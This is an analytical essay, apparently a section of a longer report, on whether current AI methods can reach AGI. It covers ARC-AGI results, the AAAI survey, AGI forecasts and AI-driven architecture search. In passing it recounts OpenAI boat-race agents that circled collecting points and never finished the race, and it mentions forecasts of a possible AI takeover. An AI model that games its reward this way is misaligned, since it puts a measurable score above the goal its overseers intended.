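Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to separate intelligence from knowledge. He has been harsher about language models than most critics, saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

The fullest statement of his case is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. People's ability to reason doesn't depend on their knowledge in this way, so models with that dependence fall short of AGI.

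Each version of the benchmark removes a way of succeeding without adapting:

| Version | Task | People | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | At least two testers solved every puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
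| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover the rules and the goal of a game by playing it | At least two of ten testers finished every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) |

Larger pretrained models made little progress on the first version, and they still do poorly if they have to answer without reasoning first. Progress came from systems that adapt during the test, either by training on the puzzle's examples or by writing a long chain of thought. This is good evidence against the 2020 form of the strict scaling view, which relied on pretraining alone.

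In ARC-AGI-3, speed counts as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A machine that needs 100 actions where people need ten gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, since a lucky player might pass the first. The scores also need care on the human side. "People solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, and the baseline for each level comes only from those who completed it. An average person off the street would score lower.

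Machines improved quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in the spring. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%, even with the standard software.

People remain far cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it. On ARC-AGI-2, the gap has nearly closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, Frieder reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors in twelve hours. That is at most 12 minutes on one processor for each of the competition's 240 puzzles, while people take about five minutes per puzzle.

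Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a company can also have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check.

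Software written for the games can have a similar effect. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games with the same weights. However, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger setting and kept the better result. Such gains can also transfer badly between games. In earlier experiments with one team's software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

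GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score is harder to dismiss, because preserving a model's reasoning is useful for any long task and gives it no hints about games. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the games. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order the model planned to make them. In a separate test where it could run code, the model wrote a route finder for a maze with guards, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols.

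These results refute the claim that transformer-based systems can't adapt to rules they have never seen, since Frieder's open model did so too. The obstacles had been training and deployment. The results don't refute the broader claim about wholly new kinds of tasks. Every game has a small grid, a few buttons, fixed rules and a way to win, and developers now know the format, whereas much human work has no clear criterion for success.

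### Forming new concepts

Cao, who used to work at DeepMind, considers invention the real weakness of language models. He compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. In his view, people keep changing their own graph of concepts, which is how they arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model has fixed weights and can only recombine what they contain. His company therefore combines language models with symbolic procedures, which manipulate explicit concepts by rules. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention, in early 2027.

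A model's ideas aren't necessarily fixed just because its weights are. A computer's processor doesn't change either, yet it can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was built. A model with a chain of thought can write down a definition, name it and use it in later steps, as GPT-6 Astra did with its notation. But it can't keep the concept after the text is gone unless some memory preserves it. To that extent, Cao's objection is about continual learning.

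The evidence from his company is thin so far. An engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing research on such lattices for decades, so both systems may have drawn on existing work.

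Goertzel also wants to combine methods. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argued that incremental improvements to language models would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though the models could be an important part of a larger system. His Hyperon project stores knowledge as a large graph that logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks can all read and change. Hyperon has no results comparable to those of the leading language models.

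*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, provides a better test of the symbolic approach. Their program AlexNot has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The combination is evidently useful when computing power is scarce. But the systems that later passed 85% included Frieder's, in which a language model writes and tests the programs itself. This system also mixes neural and symbolic methods, and it needed an ordinary code interpreter instead of a new kind of network.

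Silver takes almost the opposite view to Cao and wants to build in less human knowledge. His program AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Silver hopes the same approach can produce discoveries in any field, because a system that doesn't imitate people isn't limited to their ideas. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no product yet.

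Chess suits this method unusually well because the rules give the program a perfect simulator and every game ends with a clear result. Success can be harder to define in other tasks. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat race got points for hitting targets along the way, so they went round in circles collecting points and never finished. A system that has to run a hospital faces the same difficulty, and it can't practise on millions of patients.

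The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are the strongest evidence against both men's views. If Moshkovitz is right that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture rests on a completely new construction, a system that began with human text has already formed a new mathematical concept. But the systems' designs are secret, so this may have required a new component, and the proofs are in a field where a computer can check each idea. Inventing entropy was different because physicists had to decide what was worth measuring before anyone could check a theorem about it. No existing benchmark tests the ability to make that kind of decision.

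## How do researchers and forecasters answer, and what does that do to AGI dates?

No test can yet settle whether AGI needs a new component, so anyone who has to plan for AGI relies on expert judgement. Experts' dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because they answer different questions.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a widely quoted survey in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

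Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, while 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the question on AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Sampling error would then be five to seven percentage points either way, but respondents' choice of whether to answer is a larger source of uncertainty.

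Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of all 475 researchers doubted the scaling of large language models. The survey's own phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader because it also covers robotics, image generators and reinforcement learning. It is also vaguer, because it leaves open whether new training methods, memory and tools count as scaling. A researcher who held the broad scaling view, and expected a transformer with a good long-term memory to reach AGI, could still have answered "unlikely". The survey is therefore fair evidence that many academic researchers rejected the strict scaling view in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that they thought AGI needed a new kind of network.

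Other answers suggest that many of them did want more than neural networks. On one question, 61.8% of those who answered said that at least half of human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic techniques. But the same report's chapter on embodied AI is quite optimistic. It suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for robots with human-level abilities, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle so far.

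Francesca Rossi, who led the study and works at IBM, argues in the company's *Beyond big models* that AGI would require combining neural networks with structured reasoning. One objection in the article is that neural networks fail at arithmetic any schoolchild could do. That objection is outdated, since AI systems now solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But symbolic programs checked many of the proofs, so supporters of combining the two methods could still count them as a success.

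The respondents also had a stake in the answer. AAAI notes that companies have much easier access to the hardware that modern AI research needs. University laboratories can still lead the field if progress depends on new ideas, but few can compete if it depends mainly on scale.

### What the heads of AI companies say

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies that AI is hitting a wall. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that public opinion swings back and forth while the abilities of AI systems rise smoothly.

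The two statements are compatible. Amodei describes a trend, and a trend can stay smooth because researchers keep finding new ideas in time to sustain it. Reasoning models, for example, continued the rise in test scores after larger pretrained models had made little progress on puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1. Hassabis is asking whether the next part of the trend will need another idea as significant as reasoning models.

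Both men have commercial reasons to sound confident. Google sells access to its models and spends heavily on data centres, though Hassabis's answer also supports a large budget for basic research. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for a company whose product keeps improving. Anthropic states in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). This statement deserves somewhat more weight than a remark in an interview, because a false statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits.

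The choice between scaling and new ideas also becomes less clear beyond human-level AGI. Progress could then come from larger models, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating agents or systems that improve their successors, and several could happen at once. A group of agents might accomplish what no single agent can, without any change to their neural networks.

### What the forecasts are about

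The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on the automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

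| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) |

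Sentinel is a group of forecasters whose earlier date was 2031. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that the milestone will come this century, and they would be even later if they allowed for it never happening.

None of these milestones is quite AGI. For example, a company could replace its AI researchers with a system that cannot cook a meal or learn a customer's habits. The wording of a question also affects the forecast dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date.

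But wording cannot explain a gap of about 20 years. Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, and that is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Timing explains some of the gap, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Yet Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project already had much earlier dates in April. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that point when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Most of the gap therefore seems to be a real disagreement about how quickly automated research turns into broad ability.

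The November update was mainly a response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues convert its estimates, a roughly twofold acceleration with perhaps 80% of it due to AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about what 2^0.8 gives. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

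| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

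The close agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they all project recent trends forward and several use data from the same company. If those trends depend on a component that stops being enough in mid-2027, every method in the table would miss that change.

### How a new idea enters the model

The AI Futures Model, the project's full model, defines a milestone as an amount of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate the amount needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain twice raises it to 2, which means programmers work three times as fast. They continue the doublings until the speed-up is large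 enough for the milestone.

Such a model treats a new architecture as an efficiency improvement, interchangeable with more chips. This works well for an architecture like the transformer, which reached the same loss as an LSTM with far less computing power. It works badly if no amount of effective compute would give present methods some ability, such as learning on the job over months, because the model can represent that case only as an extremely high compute requirement.

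A simple calculation separates the two cases. The inputs here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by some year if current components are enough, and a 20% chance if they are not. If s is the probability that they are enough, the overall chance is

P = 0.8 · s + 0.2 · (1 − s)

Raising s, the confidence in current components, from 50% to 80% raises P, the chance of AGI by that year, from 50% to 68%. Each ten points added to s adds six points to P.

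The AAAI figure can't be substituted directly for s. If 76% of respondents consider an outcome unlikely, that doesn't make its probability 24%, because those respondents might all give it a 40% chance, or a 5% chance.

The 20% is just as important as s, since it depends on how quickly somebody finds the missing component. If AI systems could do much of the searching, the figure might be 60%:

| Confidence that current components are enough | Chance of AGI if people must find a missing one | Chance if AI speeds up the search |
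|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 76% |

In the last column, raising confidence from 20% to 80% increases the chance of AGI by only 12 percentage points, compared with 36 in the previous column. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research can therefore accept Hassabis's even odds and still expect AGI soon.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects several forecasts that moved earlier after METR's report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz also reports that many sceptics remain.

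Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want a pause in development, and an early AGI date makes a pause more urgent. Their estimates may still be right, and they would lose credibility if a prediction failed, but their preference for a pause is a reason to examine the evidence that AI can search for a missing component.

### Measuring an AI researcher's judgement

An AI system that searches for a missing component has to choose which experiments to run, because computing power is limited. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one processor.

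They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

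The trend depends heavily on the measure, though. The quality of the final result relative to the expert's, regardless of time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Both figures can be right if progress slows late in an attempt, because a model whose final score is only slightly better than the expert's may have matched the expert many hours earlier, which gives it a large multiplier.

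Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a published method. None contained a structural component absent from the literature. The researchers also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including rejected ones, and again found no inventions.

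However, they found none among the human submissions either. Of those submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Problems that experts solve without inventing anything cannot show whether a model can invent. A model can exceed the expert baseline on TasteVal by combining existing ideas well, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could find a missing component.

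The benchmark also provides a clear goal and a quick way to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. People looking for a missing component face an even harder task, because they may not know what to measure.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives models the research problem, and other tests suggest that they are weaker at choosing one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing.

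*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

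TASTE rewards agreement with researchers' preferences, and *IdeaTaste* rewards resemblance to what they later published, so a model that proposed a correct but unfashionable replacement for the transformer would score badly on both. Despite this flaw, the results give no reason to assume that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn rely on that assumption when they put their measurements into the AI Futures Model. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Their measurements also raise the chance, from 51% to 88%, that better research judgement alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution come faster than the last. They call these figures naive extrapolations. The calculation also assumes that judgement in leading laboratories, which run many large experiments at once,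 improves at the same rate as it does on one processor.

### AI systems that search for architectures

AI systems have already found better versions of some network components. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention and found 105 designs that they call state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, an older design, by nearly three times as much as the well-known human design Mamba2 did.

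*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a team of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, given different scientific backgrounds such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents proposed designs, reviewed one another's ideas, ran experiments and kept private notes. A scheduler gave more turns to agents whose recent ideas had worked, but reserved some for agents it had tried less often. In 80 rounds, the team produced 63 designs that it could train and test.

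The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, changes the memory matrix S that a linear-attention layer updates for each token. It adds a vector b, which contributes the same information to every lookup. For a key k, the memory returns

S k + b

If the correct value is 5 and the memory returns 3, the vector might first correct half of the error, leaving the matrix to correct the remaining 1. Information that many lookups share therefore goes into the vector, and the matrix has more room for details.

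One agent had introduced the vector, following earlier published work. Another then had the layer update the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made the model worse at finding facts. A third agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order. The resulting design compares with its baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, as follows:

| Test | Baseline, 150 million parameters | New design | Baseline, 1.3 billion parameters | New design |
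|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts hidden in a text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

The design still works at the larger size, unlike many ideas that work in small models. But its lead at finding hidden facts shrank from four percentage points to less than half a point, while its result on common-sense questions improved. It is hard to tell from only two sizes whether the overall advantage would grow or disappear in a model a thousand times larger.

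People also set the boundaries of the search. They chose linear attention, the baseline and the tests, and they fixed the depth of the network and its feed-forward parts. They also wrote the scientific backgrounds, which seem to have mattered. A search without them stopped improving after round 22, and its best design gained only about half as much over the baseline on the combined score. The experiment ran each version of the search only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

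The agents did real and useful architectural research, but they improved a known type of memory according to measures that people supplied. If AGI needs an unknown learning method, someone has to notice what is missing and devise a test for it before a search like this can begin. The search might even require the missing ability. For example, an AI researcher that cannot form new concepts may never think of the concept it lacks. Forgetting is less of an obstacle, because an AI researcher that forgets what it learned last month can still invent a better memory if it keeps good notes.

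### Why self-improvement might stay slow

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that rapid self-improvement is unlikely. Chip companies already employ thousands of engineers who use computers to design better computers, yet this has not led to runaway improvement. In his view, improvements can get harder to make as fast as we get better at making them.

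A small example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an AI system that is twice as capable does research twice as fast. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. If it takes four times as much work, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In that case, if the first doubling takes a year, all later ones would in theory fit into the following three years.

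The evidence on how fast the difficulty grows is mixed. Google reported steady progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, which fits Naam's argument, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against it. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress on their problems has come from shallow and moderate optimisation, and that it may slow when easy improvements run out.

They also apply an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which measures general ability on an index from Epoch AI. In this model, algorithmic progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises effective research effort by more than about 17%. Cunningham's team estimated the increase at about 9%, but did not include gains from choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, better choices made experiments about 16% more productive per index point. If this gain is included and AI directs all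 the research, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the benefit of better researchers.

The conclusion depends heavily on the condition that no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it stops sustaining itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Google did not meet the condition in autumn 2026, when most of its code changes still needed people.
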